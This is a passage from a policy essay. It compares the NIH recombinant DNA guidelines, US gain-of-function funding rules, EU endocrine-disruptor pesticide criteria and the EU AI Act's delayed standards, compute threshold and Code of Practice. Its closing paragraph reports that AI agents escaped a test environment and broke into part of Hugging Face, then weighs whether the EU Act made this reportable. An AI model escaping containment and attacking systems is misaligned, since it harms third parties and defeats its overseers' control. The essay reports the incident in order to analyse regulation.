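NIH first made large cuts to the requirements in a revision that took effect in January 1979, two months before the polyoma papers appeared. The revision relied heavily on expert meetings. In 1977 specialists in gut infections concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ, because causing disease takes many genes working together. Early in 1978 virologists concluded that cloned pieces of a virus were less dangerous than the virus itself. Biologists had also discovered that stretches of unrelated DNA interrupt most animal genes, so bacteria usually can't make working proteins from those genes.

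A second revision in 1980 moved most work with the standard laboratory strain to the lowest containment level, and in 1982 NIH relaxed the rules again. NIH dropped most of its strict requirements in about six years, while France took 37 years to abolish its thickness formula for boilers.

NIH could move this fast partly because the guidelines were not a statute. More than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA were introduced in Congress in 1977 and 1978, but none passed. The NIH director could therefore change a containment level by taking the committee's advice and publishing a notice. Amending the guidelines this way later became routine. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1997) lists five amendments to the 1994 version in under three years.

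The standing advisory committee also mattered because its members knew the experiments and had to revisit their guesses as requests to approve particular ones kept arriving. In 1978 the government added more members from outside science, including experts in law and public policy. This was sensible, since biologists had an interest in looser rules for biology. NIH also funded the research it regulated, much as the Atomic Energy Commission promoted the reactors it licensed.

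The guidelines had no statute behind them, and the first version bound only NIH-funded work (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies later agreed to apply the guidelines to their own researchers and could enforce them through funding, but private companies followed them voluntarily. The same approach would be much weaker for frontier AI, because private investors pay for most of the work.

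### Too narrow and too strict

The Asilomar organisers mostly limited the discussion to laboratory accidents. They set aside deliberate misuse and the ethics of altering living things, including people. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff complained in 1976 that scientists were risking irreversible changes to nature to satisfy their own curiosity.

Leaving out misuse looks worse in hindsight. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning biological weapons, which came into force a month after the conference, but was secretly building a huge weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. One of the Asilomar working groups had warned about military uses and wanted a treaty against them.

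A reasonable reply is that NIH could not have stopped a secret Soviet programme by withholding American research grants. Scientists could also answer the narrow question with experiments on mice. The NIH committee took up some of the ethical questions Asilomar had left out, and in the 1980s it began reviewing proposals for human gene therapy. But if the people who write the first rules choose only the questions they can answer, somebody else has to deal with the rest, and nobody dealt effectively with misuse.

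Other scientists objected that the rules were much too strict. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, became one of the loudest critics. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to fly to a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down in England, and ended up with rat insulin because of contamination. Researchers working with Genentech built the gene chemically instead. Because a synthetic gene can't carry a hidden virus, they needed far less containment, and they produced human insulin first.

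The critics were right that the rules greatly overstated the hazard. But in 1976 nobody had done the animal tests, and the harm was mostly a few years of delay and inconvenience. NIH's decision to go beyond Asilomar is harder to defend, since no new evidence of danger had appeared in the meantime. Decades of safe work at the lowest containment level suggest, but don't prove, that most of the early containment was unnecessary.

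The guidelines also used a questionable proxy, how a researcher made an organism. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers natural human pathogens as well as genetically altered organisms, with stricter oversight for riskier work. Comments closed on 19 October 2026.

### Defining dangerous gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research changes a pathogen so that it can do something new, such as spread more easily, often to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. The starting material is often already dangerous. In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that researchers voluntarily halted work on the virus, as biologists had done with some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974.

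This time the government struggled to define what it was regulating. Taken literally, "gain of function" includes giving a harmless bacterium the ability to make insulin. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health calls the term somewhat vague and notes that a 2024 federal policy referred to "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" instead. The policy also covered other risky work on listed agents. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter controls, gave the policy an A minus and called it clearer and more specific than the old guidance.

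The 2024 policy never took effect as planned. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed the White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which told officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they had done so.

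The order defined such research by seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful, helping it resist treatment and changing which species it infects. Research counted if it was intended to achieve or did achieve one of them and "could result in significant societal consequences", a phrase the order didn't explain.

Officials took 441 days to write the new policy. In the meantime, NIH paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

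The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) keeps the seven outcomes but broadens the definition to cover research with "a substantial risk" of producing one of them, even if the researcher isn't trying to. Federal agencies may not fund research that meets that definition. If an experiment only "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes, an independent board can recommend funding once it is satisfied that the research doesn't meet that definition. The policy does not define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates the two categories.

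A scientist might grow tuberculosis bacteria with low doses of a drug to learn how resistance develops. The bacteria may well become resistant, which is one of the seven outcomes. Whether the government can fund the experiment then depends on whether it could have "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's example is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Under the policy, the benefits for developing treatments should count too. Two sensible reviewers could disagree, but the scientist has to make a written judgement before applying for the money. Someone who fails to recognise and report unexpected dangerous research may lose federal funding for up to five years.

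In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch says the policy could be applied in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought it was meant to discourage infectious disease research generally. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology's chief strategy officer argues for spending on safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful work.

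The government describes the change as a shift from lists to risk, which is defensible because a list of dangerous agents drawn up in 2018 could not have included the virus that causes COVID-19. A ban on funding is also easier to justify now than it would have been in 1976, because an enhanced flu virus is a much more credible threat than a weakened gut bacterium. But the 1976 committee gave researchers a table they could use, even though it was guessing about the risk, while the 2026 policy requires them to predict an experiment's consequences for society and penalizes them if they are wrong.

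Detailed guidance could fix some of this. The policy required funding agencies to issue it to institutions within 120 days, or by 17 November 2026, though another passage allows departments 180 days. In *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to mid-November, Harvard Medical School was still telling researchers to watch for NIH's version, and the projects NIH had flagged were still on hold.

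## The EU ban on endocrine disruptors and its missing definition

NIH could relax its recombinant DNA guidelines quickly because no statute required them. The European Union, by contrast, put its ban on endocrine-disrupting pesticides into law in 2009. Endocrine disruptors are chemicals that harm health by interfering with hormones. The law gave the European Commission, the EU's executive, until December 2013 to propose criteria for identifying them. The Commission adopted the criteria for pesticides in April 2018, and the first bans under them came in November 2023.

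### What scientists disagreed about

Hormones are chemical messengers that glands release into the blood. Thyroid hormones, for example, guide the growth of a foetus's brain. A chemical can disrupt this system by imitating a hormone, blocking it or changing how much of it the body makes.

Scientists already had a definition from 2002, when the World Health Organization described an endocrine disruptor as a substance from outside the body that "alters function(s) of the endocrine system and consequently causes adverse health effects". The European Commission's *Defining criteria for identifying endocrine disruptors* (2016), an assessment of its options, reports wide agreement on this wording. The disagreement was mostly about what evidence should be enough to ban a substance.

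To set a limit for people, regulators usually find the highest dose of a chemical that causes no visible harm in animals and divide it by at least 100. If rats tolerate 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, people may take in 0.1. This assumes that a safe dose, or threshold, exists. Many endocrinologists doubted that one exists for hormone disruptors, because tiny amounts of hormone already act in the body and even a little of a disruptor may add to their effect. Some experiments also found effects at low doses that disappeared at higher ones, so testing only high doses would miss them. Many toxicologists answered that the body constantly corrects small hormonal changes, and that other laboratories often couldn't reproduce the low-dose results.

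PAN Europe, a group that campaigns against pesticides, states in *Hormone disrupting pesticides (EDCs)* that for these chemicals "the dose does not make the poison". That is too strong, because even if there is no safe dose, the size of the dose can still affect how much harm a chemical does.

Another dispute was about potency, or how little of a substance it takes to produce an effect. Without a potency limit, the law might cover very weak disruptors. Some of these occur naturally. For example, bisphenol F, a relative of the plastics chemical bisphenol A, forms when manufacturers make mustard. Opponents of a limit replied that a lot of a weak disruptor can do more harm than a trace of a strong one, so officials should consider potency later, together with exposure. Regulators treat most chemicals this way, but the 2009 law gave them very little scope to do so.

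It was also hard to prove that a chemical caused harm by disrupting hormones. A test on cells can show that a chemical blocks a hormone, and a test on rats can show that it reduces the size of their litters, but the first effect may not explain the second. A badly poisoned rat may have fewer pups and abnormal hormone levels simply because it is ill.

### A ban with a stand-in definition

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009* (2009) bars the EU from approving a pesticide ingredient with "endocrine disrupting properties that may cause adverse effect in humans". The ban is therefore based on hazard (what a substance can do) rather than risk, which also depends on how much of it people encounter. The main exception is for negligible exposure, which means the product is used in closed systems or otherwise out of contact with people and leaves almost no residue in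 food.

The law left the definition to the Commission and set interim criteria to apply until the Commission produced one. These criteria used the EU's existing system for classifying chemicals, in which category 2 means that officials suspect a danger but have limited evidence. A substance counted as an endocrine disruptor if it was in category 2 for both cancer and reproductive harm. Officials could also treat a substance as an endocrine disruptor if it was in category 2 for reproductive harm and was toxic to an organ that makes hormones.

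These proxies were convenient because officials could look up the classifications. But many chemicals cause cancer or infertility without affecting the hormone system, and a hormone disruptor might damage the brain without being in either category.

A 2012 law on biocides, which include disinfectants and rat poisons, followed a similar plan with wider exceptions and a stricter deadline. It required the Commission to adopt final criteria by 13 December 2013, while the pesticides law required only a draft by 14 December.

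### The missed deadline

The Commission had draft criteria by the first half of 2013. That summer the editors of 18 toxicology journals published an editorial accusing it of ignoring well-established science, particularly the principle that toxic effects have thresholds. More than 100 scientists, many of them endocrinologists, signed a reply defending the possibility of effects at very low doses. Journalists then reported that 17 of the 18 editors had past or current ties to industry. Those ties were a good reason to check the editors' arguments carefully, but they didn't settle whether thresholds exist. When the Commission's chief scientific adviser brought members of the two groups together in October, they disagreed less than their articles had suggested.

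Governments also disagreed. In 2011 Germany and the United Kingdom jointly proposed a potency limit, while Denmark proposed sorting substances by the strength of the evidence. Pesticide and chemical companies lobbied against the 2013 draft, which they expected to take useful products off the market. In July 2013 the Commission's top official ordered an assessment of the economic and other effects, and the Commission missed the deadline for setting criteria.

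Companies had a lot at stake because the wording of the definition would determine which products the EU banned. The assessment compared four options: the interim criteria, the WHO definition, the WHO definition with extra categories for weaker evidence, and the WHO definition with a potency limit. A contractor screened about 600 chemicals against them. The Food Packaging Forum, a Swiss foundation, reports that the WHO definition covered 9.2% of the chemicals, and that adding a potency limit cut this to 4.3%. Another 27.6% were suspected disruptors, so a ban that included them would have covered four times as many chemicals as the WHO definition alone.

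### Sweden v Commission

Sweden complained about the delay in October 2013. The Commission replied the following February that it planned an impact assessment and a public consultation, according to *Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2016), a note by the Council of the European Union's lawyers. In July 2014 Sweden sued the Commission over the biocides deadline. Four other governments, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents all the member states, joined the case on Sweden's side.

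The General Court of the European Union ruled for Sweden on 16 December 2015. According to the court's press release, *By failing to adopt measures concerning the specification of scientific criteria* (2015), the Commission had a "clear, precise and unconditional obligation" to adopt criteria on time. The Commission argued that critics had called its 2013 draft unscientific and harmful to the EU's internal market. The judges held that this criticism was irrelevant to the deadline, and that lawmakers had already balanced trade against health. They added that the law didn't require an impact assessment, and that the Commission would have had to meet the deadline even if it did.

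A Commission spokesperson defended the delay by calling the criteria "pioneer work at global level", according to the Food Packaging Forum. The description was fair, since no other government had set criteria that triggered a ban. But that was a reason to ask lawmakers for a later deadline, which the Commission had never done.

The court could declare that the Commission had broken the law, but it couldn't write the criteria itself. Roger (2017) warned in *Endocrine Disrupting Chemical Wars* that the judges "May Need to Strike Back Later".

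In June 2016, six months after the ruling, the Commission chose the WHO definition but required that a substance be "known to cause" harm, where the law said "may cause". ClientEarth's *Disrupted Criteria* (2017), a briefing by a group of environmental lawyers, counted four versions of the proposal by the following February. Kwon, in *E.U. to Identify Endocrine Disrupters in Pesticides*, reports that member states approved a text for pesticides on 4 July 2017 despite criticism from scientific societies. The European Parliament vetoed it that October because it exempted some pesticides designed to attack the hormones of insects and other pests. The Commission removed the exemption and adopted the pesticides criteria in April 2018, and they took effect that November. The biocides criteria, adopted in September 2017, had taken effect in June 2018.

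### The final test

The test for pesticides is in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/605* (2018). A substance is an endocrine disruptor for humans if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. It has an adverse effect on a whole animal or its offspring. The effect must be a change, for example in growth, reproduction or lifespan, that leaves the animal less able to function, cope with stress or resist other influences.
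2. It alters the way the hormone system works.
3. The alteration causes the adverse effect.

Officials must weigh all the relevant studies, including those that found nothing. They need to show only that the causal link is biologically plausible, without tracing every step. Harm to animals counts unless evidence shows it isn't relevant to people, so uncertainty about its relevance counts against the company. The European Commission explains that the test covers "known and presumed" disruptors, so animal evidence can be enough. The test excludes suspected disruptors. A parallel test for wildlife covers harm that matters for whole populations.

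Two provisions help companies, although there is no potency limit. Officials must ignore effects that are merely a by-product of general poisoning. They must also consider the "limit dose", the dose above which laboratories don't normally need to test.

The weedkiller amitrole shows how the test works, although the EU took it off the market in 2016, before the test existed. It damages the thyroid in mammals and birds, which meets the first condition. It also blocks an enzyme that the thyroid needs to make its hormones, which meets the second. When those hormones run low, the pituitary gland releases more of the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and the thyroid swells. This plausibly links the blocked enzyme to the damage, so amitrole also meets the third condition.

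Rats develop thyroid tumours more easily than people do, but people need the same enzyme, so a manufacturer would struggle to show that the effect is irrelevant to them. The company would have a stronger defence if the thyroid had changed only at doses that made the animals generally ill. Without a stronger defence, amitrole would fail, and officials would consider how much of it people absorb only if the company claimed negligible exposure.

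### What the interim criteria caught and missed

The contractor's screening included 324 pesticide ingredients. Leaving out those that the EU's bans on known or presumed carcinogens and reproductive toxins already covered, the European Commission reported these results:

| | Number of ingredients |
|---|---|
| Interim criteria | 42 |
| WHO definition | 26 |
| Both | 5 |

The interim criteria flagged 42 of the 324 substances, including only five of the 26 that the WHO definition identified. A random selection of 42 would have included about three of the 26 on average, so the criteria did only slightly better than chance.

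The screening was quick and used only existing studies. It classed benthiavalicarb and metribuzin as false positives under the interim criteria, but the EU later banned both as endocrine disruptors. It correctly identified metiram and triflusulfuron-methyl, which the interim criteria had missed and the EU also later banned.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides for the EU, had more detailed evidence on fewer substances. EFSA (2015) reviewed 41 of its assessments and found concerns about 15 substances. One met the first interim criterion although it was unlikely to disrupt hormones in mammals. Others met neither criterion but were still suspected of disrupting hormones. For example, the fungicide iprovalicarb was linked to a pattern of tumours in rats that might have had a hormonal cause.

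According to PAN Europe, the interim criteria never led to a ban. Amitrole comes closest because it met the second criterion, but EFSA had also proposed moving it to a higher category for reproductive harm, which was enough on its own to bar it. The EU normally considers a ban when an approval comes up for renewal, and it can extend the approval if the review is late. In *EFSA’s report on endocrine disrupters challenges DG SANTE’s work*, PAN Europe complained in 2015 that officials were discussing extensions for 11 of the 15 substances EFSA had just flagged.

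### Bans since 2018

When the new criteria took effect, many companies' files contained no proper tests for endocrine disruption, so authorities paused the reviews and asked for more data. By late 2026, PAN Europe listed ten substances that the EU had banned or refused to approve as endocrine disruptors, including flufenacet, whose ban takes effect in December. It named eight more that EFSA had identified as endocrine disruptors but the EU hadn't yet banned. One of the eight is the fungicide thiabendazole. EFSA had found no specific concern about it in 2015 but had asked for more studies.

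For six of the banned substances, PAN Europe also gives the year in which the approval was originally due to end:

| Substance | Original end of approval | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Metiram | 2016 | November 2023 |
| Dimethomorph | 2017 | May 2024 |
| Benthiavalicarb | 2018 | November 2023 |
| Clofentezine | 2018 | November 2023 |
| Triflusulfuron-methyl | 2019 | November 2023 |
| Buprofezin | 2021 | September 2026 |

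The average gap is about five and a half years, and farmers could often keep using a product for up to 18 months after the decision. Cyprodinil, a fungicide whose approval was due to end in 2017, is among the substances that have not yet been banned.

Some of the delay comes from the exceptions. PAN Europe describes companies first claiming negligible exposure, then arguing that farmers need the product to fight a serious danger to crops. Each claim needs its own assessment. In *EU Member States obstruct ban on harmful Endocrine-Disrupting Pesticides*, PAN Europe accuses some governments of using the second exception to keep substances on sale. Technical guidance on what counts as negligible exposure was still on the agenda when member states' experts met in December 2025, 16 years after the law introduced that exception.

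Testing is also difficult. Ricardo's *Endocrine disruptors under the spotlight* (2025), a consultancy's summary of an EFSA report, describes recurring faults in how laboratories ran one test of hormone production. The laboratories used solvents inconsistently and didn't check well enough whether the chemical dissolved and stayed stable, so assessors often couldn't confirm that the cells had been exposed to it. Some wildlife tests are poor at detecting chemicals that block male hormones. Thyroid results are hard to interpret when hormone levels change but the tissue looks normal. EFSA and pesticide manufacturers were still discussing which thyroid tests to run and how to interpret them, according to EFSA's meeting record, *Ad-hoc Meeting with Pesticides Industries Associations*.

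The Commission had to review its experience with the criteria by 10 November 2025 and published the review on 28 November. A separate EU list, which isn't limited to pesticides, covers substances under informal assessment for endocrine effects. It had 137 entries in February 2026, according to ChemRadar's *11 substances were added to the EU Endocrine Disruptor Assessment List* (2026). Some of these substances may turn out not to be disruptors.

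### Whether the ban forced a definition

The best argument for passing the ban before the criteria existed is that it gave everyone a reason to finish them. The United States had ordered the screening of pesticides for hormonal effects in 1996, but a positive result didn't trigger a ban, and by 2016 the EU still knew of no government that had set criteria for regulation. Because EU law set a deadline for the criteria, Sweden could take the Commission to court for missing it, and the Commission published a draft six months after Sweden won. The criteria then made companies run tests that had been missing from their files. As with American drug trials after 1962, a legal requirement produced evidence that companies previously had little reason to pay for.

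On the other reading, the ban only moved the dispute. The criteria adopted in 2018 are largely the WHO definition from 2002, so the EU spent nine years on a definition scientists had already written. The criteria also didn't end the argument over potency. In 2019 PAN Europe accused EFSA of reviving that argument by dismissing hormonal effects that appeared only at doses above those causing other harm. The group named four pesticides, including the common weedkiller 2,4-D. EFSA could reply that the regulation requires it to disregard hormonal effects that are by-products of general poisoning, but the dispute was still about dose.

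The ban probably forced the EU to adopt a legal test for endocrine disruptors, but it didn't make scientists agree about low doses. Moving the remaining dispute to individual substances was still an improvement, because an argument about a substance such as metiram ends when officials decide whether to ban it, while the argument about whether thresholds exist can go on indefinitely. EFSA has now reached a conclusion on at least 18 substances.

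When the Commission missed its deadline for the criteria, pesticides already on the market stayed there. This was the weakest part of the design, because the delay did not hurt the pesticides' makers, and the people who bore the risk could only wait for a government to sue. The EU has since had the same trouble with late technical standards for AI. Lawmakers could have made approvals lapse automatically until the criteria were ready. But under the interim criteria they had chosen, this would have removed dozens of products on evidence hardly better than chance, while leaving most of the likely disruptors on sale.

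## The EU AI Act and its unfinished technical standards

In 2024 the EU passed the AI Act, which, like its earlier legislation on endocrine disruptors, left key terms for others to define by a deadline. The Act covers AI systems, meaning software set up for some use, and general-purpose AI models, which developers can build into thousands of different systems. Lawmakers left the technical detail for high-risk systems to private standards bodies, and much of the detail for the most capable models to the companies that develop them.

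A system is high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in the Act, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a lift or a medical device.

The requirements for these systems are mostly open-ended. A high-risk system must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which is part of what the Act means by robustness. Its maker, whom the Act calls the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, overruling it and stopping it. An engineer cannot determine from these requirements how many errors are too many, or whether a recruiter who approves 500 rankings an hour is overseeing the system effectively. The Joint Research Centre, the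 European Commission's science service, explained in 2024 that technical standards would define how to meet the requirements in practice.

### What a company gets from a harmonised standard

A technical standard sets out in detail how to make or test something. It becomes a harmonised standard when the Commission has asked for it to support an EU law. CEN and CENELEC, two private associations that write European standards, gave the AI work to a joint committee, JTC 21. The Commission checks each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

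A system that meets the standard then has a "presumption of conformity" with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. Without a standard, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to decide what level of accuracy is appropriate, and an inspector may disagree. If the company can show that it followed a standard, the inspector has to prove that the software breaks the law anyway.

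Companies may show compliance without following the standards, but many don't want to. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI and called harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". Makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, have a further reason to want harmonised standards, because they can check their own products if they follow them but have to use an outside body if none exist.

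### Why the standards are late

In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards in ten areas by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026.

The first deadline was unrealistic. A European standard takes six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), and the Commission had allowed less than two. For the first 14 months the Act wasn't final, so the committee was writing specifications for requirements that lawmakers could still change. The committee also couldn't simply copy international standards. An existing one on managing AI within a company had goals and definitions that didn't match the Act's.

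Standards committees also find it easiest to write down what good engineers already do, but some of these requirements had no settled practice to draw on. Lawmakers more or less admitted this in the Act, which requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure accuracy and robustness.

But the unsettled safety concept can't explain the whole delay. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs of what they do, and engineers have been logging software for decades. Yet according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, the draft standard on logging was due out for public comment in February 2025 and went out in May 2026, more than 15 months late.

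CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures the two bodies took in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that did well at the public comment stage could skip the final vote, and the committee would deal with the comments in the standard's next version. Companies could therefore start relying on a standard for protection before the committee had answered the objections to it.

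The plan was to finish the AI Act's technical standards by the end of 2026. The first, EN 18286, came out in July, as announced in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That month, the European Parliament's researchers found that all the others were still under development.

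EN 18286 covers quality management, the procedures and records a company uses to keep its work in order. It probably came first because writing it requires the least understanding of the safety concept. A committee can agree on how a company should assign tasks and keep records without agreeing on how accurate a recruitment tool must be.

The standard on risk management is harder to write because the Act requires the risk that remains after precautions to be "acceptable" but gives no measure of acceptability. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), a trade union publication, reports that the committee finished a draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope. Germany's public comment period did not end until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

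### The Digital Omnibus

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and on 8 July 2026 lawmakers adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Lawmakers' reasons for the delay included the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

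| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on the Act's list, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission had wanted the rules to start a set time after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than the new dates. Lawmakers removed the link to readiness and made the new dates fixed. This gave companies certainty but cost the public the chance of an earlier start. If the standards are late again, the rules will apply without them unless lawmakers grant another delay. The Commission can write "common specifications", which substitute for a missing standard and give companies the same presumption of conformity.

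For some systems, the delay will last beyond the new dates, because those already on the market when the rules start have to comply only if their design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that providers can keep selling new copies of these systems. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

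Lawmakers didn't always wait for standards. In the same regulation, they banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems built to make such material, and systems that foreseeably produce it and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

That phrase is also open-ended, and no harmonised standard defines it. But the harm is clear, and a tester can see from the output that a safeguard has failed. It is much harder to tell whether a recruitment tool is accurate enough.

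### Accuracy, from the Act to the draft

Article 15 of the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't specify a metric or a minimum. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, of which 10 show a tumour. A system that calls every scan healthy is right 990 times, so it is 99% accurate, but it misses every tumour. Another system finds nine of the ten tumours and wrongly flags 50 healthy patients. It is right 949 times, so it is 94.9% accurate, but doctors would prefer it. A good metric would have to reflect how much worse it is to miss a tumour than to call back a healthy patient, and statistics alone can't determine how much worse it is.

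The committee first planned to cover accuracy and robustness in a single draft, prEN 18229-2. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia lists that draft's comment period as closing on 6 January 2026. But StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from an EU-backed standards project, lists accuracy as a separate draft, prEN 18229-4. DIN's page of the same name still has the old title for part 2, with a German draft edition due in January 2027, but its summary describes transparency. The committee has apparently divided the work into more parts, and not all the catalogues reflect the change.

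According to its summary, the accuracy draft is meant to provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, and is not specific to any sector. The standard could usefully explain how to choose a metric, how to test and how to report the results, but it could hardly set one minimum accuracy level for both systems that read tumour scans and systems that screen job applications. The provider will therefore probably have to decide what level is "appropriate" and write down the reasons.

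Later standards for particular products could add numbers. In the Omnibus, lawmakers told the Commission to request standards that combine the Act's requirements with those of existing product laws, but the committee has to finish the general ones first.

### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021 for AI systems with a particular purpose. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't asked anyone to write harmonised standards for these models.

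The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. The definition includes no threshold for a "significant" impact.

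Officials would struggle to apply this to every new model, so lawmakers added a compute threshold. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure that California uses. Engineers often estimate the number of operations like this:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25, and the provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission.

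The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold without a new law. American officials also raised the old export limits on supercomputers without new laws, but they still couldn't keep up with advances in computing.

The Act defines the most capable models by comparison with the current frontier, but its compute threshold stays fixed until someone changes it. As computing gets cheaper, the presumption will cover more models that are far behind the frontier. It can also miss dangerous models trained with more efficient methods. Officials can designate those models individually, but only if they find out about them.

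### How a provider decides that its model is safe enough

A provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 and about three weeks later began asking companies about their safety practices, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, explained to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

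The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed that summer, and Meta refused. Under its safety and security chapter, a provider works through roughly these steps:

1. Write a safety framework that explains how the company will assess and manage risks, and send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
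2. Identify the risks. The Code names four that every signatory must consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. The provider must also look for others.
3. Describe how each risk could lead to harm, run evaluations, gather other evidence, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is.
4. Set acceptance criteria for each risk. These are normally tiers of measurable capability, including at least one that the model has not reached.
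5. Compare the model and its safeguards with the criteria, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests.
6. Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model, and assess it again.
7. Explain the decision to the AI Office in a model report.

The fourth step largely determines whether a model is released. Suppose a company tests whether its model can guide a novice through the steps of making a pathogen. It considers a score of 50% unacceptable and leaves a margin of 10 points, so it will release the model only if the score is below 40%. A rival sets its limit at 70% with the same margin. A model that scores 55% is too dangerous for the first company to release but acceptable to the second. Both companies have to justify their limits to the AI Office, but the Code does not specify either limit.

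The Code also lets a provider skip independent outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as another that has already been through the assessment process. This saves work but depends on the earlier assessment having been right.

The Code is more specific about organisation. It requires companies to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and checking that the arrangement works. Even this commitment needed explaining, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) contains a legal analysis of it and a detailed checklist.

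A provider can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but doing so gives it no presumption of conformity, as lawmakers confirmed in the Omnibus. The AI Office can still demand information, test a model, order it off the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A recent open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), argued that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. It urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing and evaluation results. Officials would need this capacity to challenge a company's tests, but they couldn't use it to determine whether 50% or 70% was the right limit.

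### What counts as a serious incident

Incident reporting ought to be easier to regulate than acceptable risk, since the event has already happened and nobody has to predict it. A provider of a model with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. But lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems and didn't adapt it when they added the rules on models. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

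- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that many of these terms are vague or undefined and that industry had complained about the confusion.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents were involved, and 700 of them joined the attack. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026) checks the attack against the Act's definition of a reportable incident. Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and no public evidence pointed to a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. The remaining criterion is harm to property, which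 seems to cover only physical objects. On a literal reading, the attack might not have been reportable.

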